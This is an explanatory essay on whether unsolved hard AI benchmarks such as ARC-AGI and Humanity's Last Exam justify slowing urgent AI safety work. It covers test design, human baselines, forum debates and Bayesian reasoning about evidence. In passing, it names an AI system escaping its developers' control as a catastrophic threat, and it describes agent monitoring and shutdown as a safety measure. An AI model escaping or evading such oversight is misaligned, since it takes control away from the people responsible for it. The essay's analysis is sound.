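# Whether unsolved hard benchmarks justify relaxing short-timeline AI safety priorities

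## What are the hard benchmarks, and what are short-timeline priorities?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Once the best systems all score near the top, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated, or solved. This happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects that was once a serious challenge for language models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) notes that the leading models scored above 90% on it by early 2025.

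A benchmark is unsolved if the best AI systems still score well below the maximum, or well below people. The usual examples are ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Test designers keep producing new benchmarks as AI systems solve the old ones. Some people argue that if the best AI fails puzzles an ordinary adult can do in a few minutes, then AI capable of causing a catastrophe must be a long way off, and the most urgent safety work can slow down.

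### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, alongside a paper on how to measure intelligence. Chollet objected that most benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, so every task had to be new to the test-taker, and none could depend on language or schooling. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children acquire very early and which includes counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist.

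*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the ARC-AGI task format. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker works out the rule, applies it to a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the correct output. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. Many tasks in ARC-AGI-1 have a single rule, such as "objects fall down", where shapes that float in the input grid lie at the bottom of the output grid.

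The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new version kept the grids but made the rules harder to find. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) presents one task in which coloured rectangles with holes work as a key. Any shape with the same number of holes as a rectangle should get that rectangle's colour, but the test-taker isn't told that the rectangles are a key. When the foundation tried such tasks on the AI systems of the day, they looked for symmetries and reflections but missed that one thing stood for another, according to the launch announcement (ARC Prize, 2025).

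In a 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1, the entries together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by brute force, with programs that tried huge numbers of candidate rules until one fitted. To prevent this, the foundation removed tasks that brute force could solve from the new version's test sets. It keeps two of those sets, of 120 tasks each, out of public view so that developers cannot train on the answers.

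ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having no instructions, no rules and no stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Each press or click is one turn. An AI player gets a standard prompt of a few sentences, saying that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply. It has to work out everything else by acting and watching what changes.

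One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how one model tackled it. The model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat, then modelled how the patrols moved, checking its predictions against what it saw. The designers intended roughly this sequence. Each game opens with an easy level that teaches the basic interaction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

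*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores each level by dividing the number of actions the median successful human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result, with a cap slightly above full marks. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human figure is 10 gets 1% for that level. Each level is weighted by its number, so level four counts four times as much as level one. An AI that finished every level of every game but used twice as many actions as the human baseline throughout would score 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed to win or that it won inefficiently.

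### What "humans can solve it" means

The ARC-AGI tests are supposed to be easy for people and hard for AI, so the human results matter as much as the AI results. For ARC-AGI-1, the human check was limited to two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the hidden tasks.

For ARC-AGI-2 the foundation ran a proper study. It brought 407 people into a conference room for 90-minute sessions, paid them $115 to $150 each, and added $5 for every task they solved. Participants came from many professions, and neither their occupation nor their experience with programming or puzzles clearly predicted how well they did. A task survived only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. (Some tasks have more than one test grid, and at this stage solving one of them was enough.)

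The foundation's figure of 100% for humans means that at least two people on the panel could do each task, not that any one person could do them all. The launch announcement put the average tester at about 60%. Chollet and colleagues later reported that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged task by task. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, gives a lower estimate of 53% or less for the hidden tasks used for AI systems' official scores. Its reasoning is that an average of about 4.8 people solved each of those tasks, out of nine or ten who tried, and that easier public tasks raise the foundation's averages.

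The testers had a fixed amount of time and earned money per solution, which gave them a reason to skip hard puzzles and look for easier ones. These numbers may therefore understate what the same people could do if they spent longer on the hard puzzles. Still, an AI that scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2 is close to a typical tester, even though the leaderboard shows it 40 points behind "humans".

The foundation used a similar rule for ARC-AGI-3. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with about ten people per game, and kept a game only if at least two people finished every level without having seen the game before. The 135 games in the benchmark still vary a good deal in difficulty. In the public set, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports one game that all ten players finished and another that only two of twelve finished. The same release changed the human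 efficiency baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, because a single lucky run could set a standard that hardly anyone would meet.

AI systems have since largely solved both newer versions. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports leaderboard scores of 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 for a system built on a freely available model and running on limited hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when run with software that preserves its reasoning between turns.

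### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), by contrast, tests expert knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, gathered its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail. Another asks for the closed syllables in a Hebrew psalm verse, according to current research on a medieval pronunciation tradition. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, as Riemer and Peter (2026) note in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*.

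Every question has a short, definite answer that a computer can mark. About a quarter are multiple choice, and about one in seven comes with an image. The organisers excluded open-ended questions and matters of opinion. They also excluded anything related to weapons of mass destruction, so the exam omits some of the knowledge that worries safety researchers most.

Phan and colleagues first tested each question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. They kept a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve these questions in one round and picked the best in a second. A $500,000 prize fund and the offer of co-authorship encouraged submissions. When the exam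 came out in early 2025, the models scored in single digits or not far above, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly by design.

Unlike ARC-AGI, HLE has no panel of ordinary testers for comparison. Most people would get nearly all of its questions wrong, and so would most professors outside their own field. A low score on HLE means a model performs worse than many specialists combined, not worse than ordinary paid study participants, as a low score on ARC-AGI-2 does.

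### What the makers say the tests are for

The ARC Prize Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, each at least as efficiently as they do. The foundation says its series of tests is meant to measure the "residual gap" between present AI and AGI. It calls that gap a moving target and expects to replace each test as AI improves. It also aims to push researchers towards new ideas, and runs contests with large prizes to encourage this.

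Other people define AGI by economic output, as a system that can automate most paid work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls this a useful goal but a wrong measure of intelligence. The difference matters for safety because a system could in principle take over much valuable work, or do much damage, while learning new skills less efficiently than a person does.

The foundation does not treat a solved test as proof of AGI. It said so when it launched ARC-AGI-3 and again after GPT-6 Astra's result, adding that the games have fixed rules and definite endings and are less open-ended than the real world. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to join the project, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that people can be very confident AGI has not arrived as long as the benchmark remains unsolved. The benchmark is therefore meant to give stronger evidence that AGI is absent than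 that it has arrived. This claim is only about whether AGI, as the foundation defines it, exists now. It leaves open when AGI might arrive and what a system short of AGI could do.

Phan and colleagues make a narrower claim for HLE. They write that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own or is AGI. They do hope that policymakers will use the scores as a common reference point when discussing where AI is heading, what the risks are and what governments should do.

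### Short timelines and the work that suits them

In AI safety, a person's "timelines" are their guesses about when AI will reach some level of ability. Someone with short timelines thinks that AI able to cause a catastrophe may arrive within a few years. The catastrophe might be an engineered pandemic that AI helped a small group to start, a cyberattack that disables essential services, or an AI system that escapes its developers' control. A person can hold this view and act on it while putting the chance of such AI arriving that soon at one in ten, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

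Short-timeline priorities are the safety work that people choose because it helps even if dangerous AI arrives soon. One example is monitoring AI agents, which companies already let write code and operate computers for hours with little supervision. A monitoring team records what the agents do, has people or a second AI model review the records, and stops an agent that does something alarming. A company can set this up in months, and it is useful from the first day.

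Another short-timeline priority is securing model weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Protecting the weights means limiting how many employees can access the files and noticing when a large amount of data starts to leave the company. Emergency plans are even cheaper. A company or government decides in advance who can order a shutdown, who must be told, and what happens to the hospitals and banks that depend on the system. Short-timeline priorities also include rules that a legislature could pass soon, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents or to let outsiders test a powerful model before release.

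Other safety work needs about a decade. Examples include a mathematical theory that lets a developer prove what an AI system will try to do, a full account of what goes on inside a large neural network, and a treaty with its own inspectors. Any of these could be more valuable than monitoring if there is time to finish it. The two kinds of work overlap, since a partial understanding of neural networks can already help a monitoring team, but funders and researchers still have to choose between them based on how long they think they have.

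Relaxing short-timeline priorities means shifting effort away from the quick work. A foundation might move its grants from monitoring to doctoral fellowships. An engineer might leave a security team for a theoretical project. A campaign group might stop lobbying for an incident-reporting bill, or a government might delay when such a law takes effect. Some of these moves are riskier than others because they are harder to reverse. A foundation can move its money back the following year, but a bill that misses its chance to pass may not get another for a long time. Some people who favour relaxing want the same amount of safety work on a slower schedule, while others would rather spend the money on something other than AI.

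All of them need a reason to think there is time, and a low score on a hard benchmark is one reason people give. Is an unsolved benchmark strong enough evidence that dangerous AI is far away to justify cutting back the work that would matter most if it were close?

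## How does the argument from low scores to distant danger run?

Written out in full, the argument has six steps. T stands for whichever hard test the best AI systems currently fail.

1. Current AI systems fail test T.
2. Any AGI would pass T.
3. So current systems are not AGI.
4. Progress on T is slow, so AGI is far off.
5. Only AGI, or something near it, is gravely dangerous.
6. So urgent safety work can be relaxed.

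Only step 3 is a strict deduction. If every AGI would pass the test and today's systems fail it, then today's systems are not AGI. Step 1 is a measurement. For example, Chollet (2026) reported in March that the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Step 2 is a claim about what general intelligence involves, so people who agree on every score can still disagree about it.

Step 4 is a forecast, but part of it is sound. If an AGI has to be able to pass T, then AGI cannot arrive before some system can pass T. Someone who sees a 20% chance of AI passing T within three years therefore can't consistently put the chance of AGI in those three years above 20%. But the 20% has to come from a judgement about how fast scores will rise, not from a low score alone. Once a system passes T, the limit disappears and the argument needs a new test.

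Step 5 is a claim about which abilities are dangerous, and its phrase "or something near it" leaves a gap in the argument. Step 2 says only that AGI would pass T, so a system just short of AGI might fail T and still be dangerous. A defender could close the gap by claiming that near-AGI systems would also pass T, or that nothing short of full AGI is dangerous, but both claims are harder to defend than the ones they replace. Step 6 is a decision that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much safety work that likelihood justifies.

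### Yarrow Bouchard's case

Yarrow Bouchard makes the clearest written case for the first four steps in two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them fund AI safety or work on it. Bouchard published *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025) on 6 April under the name Yarrow, and *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) on 1 May.

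The May post responded to the ARC-AGI-2 score of o3, a "reasoning" model that OpenAI had just released. Such models work through a problem at length before answering. On its medium setting, o3 scored 3%, while the average human tester scored about 60%. On its highest setting, it timed out or gave no answer on most of the tasks. Bouchard took the 3% score as clear evidence that the best models had far less general intelligence than people, and thought ARC-AGI-2, and later ARC-AGI-3, could serve as a reminder that such models were "not close to AGI".

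Bouchard was partly answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had declared that o3 was AGI. Steps 1 to 3 are enough to answer Cowen, if one accepts that an AGI would have to do well on the test. The further claim that AGI is "not close" requires a forecast of how many years away it is, because a score of 3% measures only the share of puzzles a model solved.

Like the test's makers, Bouchard held that failing is evidence against AGI but passing isn't evidence for it. The post uses hangman as an analogy. If o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, couldn't play hangman, it was probably far from AGI, but a later model that could play wouldn't thereby be AGI. Another forum member, Ben West, replied that o4-mini had just played hangman perfectly well with him. Bouchard explained that the model had trouble when it had to choose the word. It had denied that "butterfly" contained a B, and in another game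 it had rejected every vowel before revealing that the word was "schmaltziness". West then had the model choose the word, and it again played fine. The two had reached opposite conclusions about what the same model could do. A benchmark is better evidence than either of their games because it gives every model the same tasks under the same rules, but it too shows only what a model did when tested.

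Bouchard judged that models were better than two years earlier, "but only somewhat", and expected about as much improvement over the next two years. He acknowledged that this was an informal, subjective impression, but saw no reason to expect progress fast enough to get from o3 to AGI within five years. He had no idea how long ARC-AGI-2 would last, but wouldn't have been surprised if the top score was still under 60% on 1 January 2026. Greg Colbourn, another forum member, reported in the thread that January that the top score was 54%. Bouchard's prediction was right, but the score had been 3% eight months earlier, so progress on the test had been fast.

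Bouchard's case always rested on more than puzzles. The April post lists more than a dozen reasons for doubting that AGI was near. Models made basic mistakes in everyday use, such as failing to see that an event in 2025 could not have caused one in 2024. Stock market investors did not seem to expect AGI within five years. Fully autonomous driving had disappointed for years, and some well-known people predicting AGI soon had been wrong about similar predictions before. Bouchard also thought that AGI would need deep scientific discoveries that nobody was on the verge of making.

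Two of the other reasons came with data. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, had surveyed 475 people, mostly academics and about a fifth of them students. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence of doubt among researchers, but the question was about current approaches, so a researcher could give that answer and still expect someone to find a better method soon. On productivity, Bouchard cited a study of customer support workers who used an AI assistant. The less skilled workers gained most, while the best ones gained little and did slightly worse on some measures of quality. That fits the view that the models of the time were far from replacing skilled people, but it is weak evidence about what models would be able to do five years later.

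These other grounds don't depend on ARC-AGI, so a case for long timelines could survive without it. Bouchard grew more confident over the year and, in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (October 2025), saw "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years.

### The replies

A commenter called calebp objected that the puzzles were "adversarially selected" to be hard for models, so a low score soon after release was to be expected. In the April thread, calebp accepted the score as weak evidence that models struggle with new kinds of problems. But anyone who used the models had already noticed that they were much better at some things than at others, so the score added little.

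Bouchard replied that the timing shouldn't matter, because a model that can really generalise ought to solve a simple, unfamiliar puzzle whether the puzzle came out before or after the model. This is a good defence of the test as a measure of what models lacked in April 2025. It supports the forecast less well, because developers can use a test built around the weaknesses of one generation of models to decide what to improve in the next.

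The longest dispute was about the shape of the trend. Bouchard listed seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, as scoring 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and remarked that a chart of them would be mostly a flat line. West answered that exponential growth looks like that at the start. Scores had risen from 0.8% for the reasoning model o1 to 4% for o3 in about a year, which is more than two doublings, although West also called forecasting from so few points "a cursed endeavor". Bouchard pointed out that a person who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow has also achieved a spectacular growth rate, which matters only if it continues.

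Colbourn objected that most of the models on the list were not reasoning models, and that the leaderboard by then put two of the seven slightly above zero. Bouchard had used the figures from the test's launch announcement in March. Colbourn then predicted that the models might not have learned to solve this kind of puzzle yet, and that "in a generation or two" they might do so and jump to very high scores, as had happened on many other benchmarks. This prediction appears in a fuller copy of the thread, under *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*.

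Bouchard's best reply was that a theory of sudden takeoff fits any level of present performance. People had predicted one before ChatGPT and before the game-playing system AlphaGo, and no low score had ever counted against their predictions. This is a fair complaint about anyone who says AGI could arrive at any moment but never says what would change their mind. Colbourn's prediction was easier to check because it concerned a particular test and gave a rough time, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 did then jump.

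Calebp also doubted that the puzzles had much to do with AI that would change the world. Calebp thought people should revise a forecast because of ARC-AGI only if they were very confident that "abstract shape rotation problems" matter for concrete ones, or if they cared more about some notion of intelligence than about the automation of intellectual work. If models were having less economic effect than expected, calebp suspected that the length of task they could handle explained it better than a lack of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

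Bouchard thought that models failed at simple puzzles and were of limited use in real jobs for related reasons, and that their absence from productivity statistics was no coincidence. If so, a model's puzzle scores and its usefulness at work should rise together. In spring 2025 the main support for this idea was that both were low, which is also what one would see if they were unrelated.

In January 2026 David Mathers challenged step 2, the claim that any AGI would pass. Mathers, who has a doctorate from Oxford, had tried one ARC puzzle and couldn't solve it in a few minutes. Mathers argued that people are general intelligences, so solving every puzzle can't be a requirement for being one. Bouchard tried the same puzzle and admitted missing one of its rules. The objection works against anyone who demands a perfect score. But a score of 3% still counts against a model, and Mathers expected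 to beat any AI across the whole set. The objection becomes more important once scores approach those of ordinary people, because a defender of step 2 then has to say what counts as a pass.

### The makers' narrower claim

Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation make weaker claims than the six steps require. In a January 2025 post that Bouchard quoted to calebp, Chollet wrote that failing ARC-AGI-1 showed a near-total inability to solve problems in unfamiliar situations. He wrote that passing it showed that a system had some fluid intelligence, but revealed "rather little" about how much. When the foundation previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, it wrote on its website, as quoted by The Decoder, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."

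The foundation's president, Gregory Kamradt, told Push to Talk that this was a falsifiable claim. The claim covers only steps 1 to 3. It is a response to people such as Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who was saying in spring 2026 that the industry had already "achieved AGI".

Bouchard understood the test in much the same way, which makes step 4 harder to defend. In the April thread, Bouchard stressed that the foundation had designed ARC-AGI-2 to be solvable with some new ideas by systems well short of AGI, and hoped to see it solved within a few years, not ten. AGI can't arrive before the test is solvable, but if the designers expect lesser systems to solve it within a few years, the test rules out AGI only for those few years.

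Some of the people behind the tests did make their own forecasts. ARC Prize's *2024 University Tour* (2024) advertised its talks with the line "AGI Progress Has Stalled" and told students that the field was no closer to true general intelligence than in 2017. That December an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet wrote, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. In spring 2026 the game developer Lukas Donkers told Push to Talk, as a personal view, that only a completely new kind of system would solve ARC-AGI-3, and that no big lab would do it with money and computing power. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to full marks within the year. Results like these cannot refute the foundation's official claim, which is only about the present.

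### From timelines to policy

Bouchard's two spring posts are about dates, and neither calls for cutting safety work. A forum post from late 2025, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, comes closer, urging effective altruists to re-examine their belief in imminent AGI, preferably before an expected crash in AI investment forces them to. Its main evidence is weak profits, the rising cost of improving models and the doubts of prominent researchers, rather than low scores on hard tests. It also complains that people were too impressed by models' *high* scores on "contrived, abstract benchmarks". One commenter agreed that the movement had overestimated how near AGI was, but thought that even a 10% chance was more than enough to justify the movement's work. A person can therefore accept the first four steps, or at least think them probable, and still reject the last one.

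The most prominent political statement of this kind followed the August 2025 release of GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the whole statement and endorsed it. Sacks wrote that people who feared AI had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent, but that the leading models were instead clustering around similar benchmark scores and kept overtaking one another. He called predictions of apocalyptic job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself" and thought the likeliest AI dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power.

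Sacks concluded that the danger had been exaggerated because an expected sign, one company pulling far ahead of the others, had not appeared. His reasoning resembles the six-step argument, in which the missing sign is a pass on a hard test. Similar scores are good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead. They are much weaker evidence about when several companies might build something dangerous at roughly the same time, since models can have similar scores when all of them are very capable. Sacks allowed that the situation could change, and the statement announced no cut to any safety programme.

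In *GPT-5 hot take*, the AI critic Gary Marcus noted that a rival model, Grok 4, had beaten GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, a hard benchmark, and that OpenAI had left the comparison out of its launch presentation. He cited this as evidence that GPT-5 was "not a giant leap forward", which is a judgement about one product.

Others worried that politicians would conclude more than the evidence supported. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that talk of preparing for transformative AI would "seem less urgent", and that people like Sacks would have a false sense of security. The newsletter argued that nobody should have expected a leap, because GPT-5 was a refinement and not a much larger model. GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend in the evaluation group METR's time-horizon measure, which tracks how long a task AI can complete. The warning came within days of the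 launch and doesn't establish that any policymaker changed a policy as a result.

Mike Knoop, Chollet's co-founder, comes closest to linking ARC-AGI itself to a policy of waiting. In a 2024 Sequoia Capital interview, *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, he called the idea that superintelligence would end very badly a "mythical story" with no grounding in empirical evidence. He argued that good policy has to start from what systems can and can't do, and that regulators who act earlier risk cutting off very good futures. He also said that one of Chollet's aims was a public benchmark that would let policymakers, among others, see how close AGI was. At the time, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was about 39%, and the prize required 85%.

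In the same interview, Knoop said that current kinds of model might be "within spitting distance" of AGI in the economic sense. If AI that fails ARC-AGI could soon do most economically useful work, a regulator who watches only ARC-AGI could miss a very large change. Knoop's rule also requires regulators to reconsider when scores rise, so it can justify waiting only if a government would have enough time to act between a high score and serious harm.

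## Is an unsolved benchmark as weak a signal as a solved one?

Whether an unsolved benchmark is as weak a signal as a solved one depends on the test. When AI systems solve a hard benchmark, a sceptic can fairly reply that passing a test doesn't make a system dangerous. Someone with short timelines can then argue that if a solved benchmark is weak evidence of danger, an unsolved one is equally weak evidence of safety. That is a claim about probabilities, so even-handedness alone doesn't justify it.

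### One test, two likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, the result is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's mind. The result is strong evidence for the hypothesis if the ratio is well above 1, and strong evidence against it if the ratio is close to 0.

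Take the hypothesis that dangerous AI is near, meaning that AI able to cause a catastrophe will arrive within about three years. Every benchmark then has two likelihood ratios:

- For "solved", the chance that AI has solved the test if danger is near, divided by the chance that it has solved the test if danger isn't near.
- For "unsolved", the chance that the test is still unsolved if danger is near, divided by the chance that it is still unsolved if danger isn't near.

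A person updates a belief by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability that danger is near, which is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

The first example is a test that has almost nothing to do with danger. Rapid general progress would still make a solution slightly more likely, so the chance that AI has solved it might be 0.5 if danger is near and 0.4 if not. The ratio for "solved" is 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25, which raises a 30% probability that danger is near to 35%. The ratio for "unsolved" is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83, which lowers the 30% to 26%. Both changes are small and about the same size, so the person with short timelines is right about the symmetry for a test like this.

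A necessary-condition test is one that any dangerous system would pass, though plenty of harmless systems might pass it too. Suppose the chance that AI has solved such a benchmark is 0.98 if danger is near and 0.80 if not. A solution then raises a 30% estimate that danger is near only to 34%, because AI would probably have solved the benchmark anyway. If the benchmark is unsolved, the likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 0.1, and the estimate falls from 30% to 4%. A sceptic can therefore consistently give little weight to a solved benchmark and take great comfort from an unsolved one, provided the dangers require the skills it tests.

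A solved benchmark can also be the stronger signal. Suppose 20% of dangerous systems and 2% of harmless ones would pass a very demanding test. Solving it multiplies the odds that a system is dangerous by ten, raising the probability from 30% to 81%. If the test is unsolved, the probability falls only to 26%, because most dangerous systems would fail it too. Relying on such a test for reassurance would be a serious mistake.

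### Why the possible results must balance

A person can check figures like these before seeing any result, because the average of the possible later probabilities, each weighted by how likely it is, has to equal the starting probability. The chance that danger is near is the chance that danger is near and the test is solved, plus the chance that danger is near and the test is unsolved. Writing H for "danger is near", this gives

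P(H) = P(H if solved) × P(solved) + P(H if unsolved) × P(unsolved).

For the necessary-condition test, the overall chance of a solution is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.80, or about 85%. So there is an 85% chance of ending at 34% and a 15% chance of ending at 4%, for a weighted average of 30%. For the very demanding test, there is a 7% chance of ending at 81% and a 93% chance of ending at 26%, which also gives a weighted average of 30%.

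Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. In writing about AI it is better known as conservation of expected evidence, after an essay of that name by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, Yudkowsky explains that if you will probably see weak evidence for a claim, there must also be a small chance that you will see strong evidence against it. His main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and even a good one, because witches try to seem virtuous. They could not have learned anything from a woman's life if every possible life supported the same verdict.

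If an unsolved test makes danger less likely, a solved one must make it more likely, if only slightly. This rules out some positions on both sides of the benchmark debate. Bouchard's considered view is consistent with it. In the comments on the April 2025 post, Bouchard, writing as Yarrow, said that a high ARC-AGI-2 score would show incremental progress towards AGI, and that several more years of low scores would show that progress is slow. On the other side, someone who would have been alarmed if AI had solved ARC-AGI-3 in its first week should have become a little less worried when it didn't.

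The rule also limits how long reassurance can last. Suppose a person lowered their estimate from 30% to 4% because any dangerous system would pass a certain test and no system yet could. Once a system passes, they need another reason to keep the estimate at 4%.

### Straws, hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists have names for these kinds of evidence in process tracing, a method of explaining a single event, such as a war or an election result, by looking for telling evidence within the case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests, building on earlier work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. A straw-in-the-wind test makes a hypothesis somewhat more or less plausible. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain viable, but passing doesn't confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, but failing one doesn't rule it out. A doubly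 decisive test, which is rare, confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the rest.

| Kind of test | Chance of a solution if danger is near / if not | Ratio for solved / unsolved | 30% becomes, if solved / unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind (almost unrelated to danger) | 0.5 / 0.4 | 1.25 / 0.83 | 35% / 26% |
| Hoop (necessary condition) | 0.98 / 0.80 | 1.2 / 0.1 | 34% / 4% |
| Smoking gun (few dangerous systems pass) | 0.2 / 0.02 | 10 / 0.82 | 81% / 26% |
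| Doubly decisive | 0.98 / 0.02 | 49 / 0.02 | 95% / 1% |

According to BetterEvaluation's guidance for programme evaluators, failing a smoking-gun test weakens an explanation without eliminating it, as in the fall from 30% to 26%. Names like "smoking gun" are convenient, but they can make evidence seem more clear-cut than it is. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) reworked an earlier study that had used the named tests, replacing them with explicit probabilistic reasoning, which they consider a better foundation for such research.

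Hoop tests need the most care, because a small doubt about the premise can stop a failed test from ruling out a hypothesis. Collier illustrates this with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer dies from a savage blow to the head. If a timid man could never strike such a blow, then Simpson, a timid suspect, fails a hoop test and Holmes can rule him out. But if a timid man is merely unlikely to do it, Simpson's timidity is only straw-in-the-wind evidence of his innocence, and he remains a suspect.

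ARC-AGI-3 is a similar case. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but scored so low on simple puzzle games. This was partly due to the harness, the software around the model during the test. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI used a harness that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. Whether the later GPT-6 Astra had solved the benchmark also depended on the harness. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% when its reasoning carried over between turns.

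Such problems affect the evidence from an unsolved result much more than the evidence from a solved one. Suppose there is a 15% chance that an unsuitable harness makes every system fail a necessary-condition test, whatever its abilities. The chance of a solution then falls from 0.98 to 0.83 if danger is near, and from 0.80 to 0.68 if it is not. A solved result still raises the probability that danger is near from 30% to 34%, because a pass shows that the harness worked. But an unsolved result now lowers that probability only to 18%, rather than to 4%.

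The hoop is also weakened by timing, because a dangerous system only has to pass the test by the time it exists, which could be two years from now. Suppose the 30% consists of a 5% chance that a dangerous system already exists and a 25% chance that one will arrive during the next three years. If every existing system fails even a perfect necessary-condition test, that removes only the 5%. If the failures are no evidence about future systems, the probability falls to 25/95, or 26%, the same figure as for the test that had almost nothing to do with danger. Reaching 4% requires assuming that AI would solve the test years *before* it became dangerous. The ARC Prize Foundation's claim that AGI doesn't exist while its test is unsolved is only about the present, so it doesn't support such a long lead.

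### Tests built from failures

The discussion so far has treated the test as if someone had picked it without knowing how AI systems would do, but the makers of hard benchmarks choose tasks because current models fail them. They have little reason to release a test that models already pass, so the score at launch is low whether or not danger is near. If the chance of a low launch score is 0.99 when danger is near and 1 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.99, and a 30% estimate that danger is near falls to 29.8%.

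Choosing questions because a model fails them can discard a lot of information about the model's ability. Suppose question writers have 1,000 questions, of which a strong model can answer 900 and a weak model 500. They make one test from the 100 questions the strong model gets wrong and another from the 500 the weak model gets wrong. Each model scores zero on the test made against it. The gap between the models appears only in how many questions the writers had to go through to find a failure.

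Fewer than one in five logged attempts to write a question for Humanity's Last Exam produced one that the models failed. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) proposes occasional contests to compare several systems by how hard it is to collect valid questions that each one fails. If questions that the best models fail kept getting harder to find, that would be better evidence of progress than the launch score of any one exam.

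Studies of older benchmarks confirm that filtering out questions a model answers correctly lowers scores. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its developers threw out the questions that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote more questions inspired by the remaining ones and didn't filter those. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) compared the two sets and found that models from the GPT-3 family did significantly better on the unfiltered questions.

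*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that adversarial filtering generally lowers the performance of all models, and more so when a stronger model does the filtering. The filtering also tends to select examples that human annotators disagree on. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from questions with no agreed answer, which even a very capable system would keep "failing".

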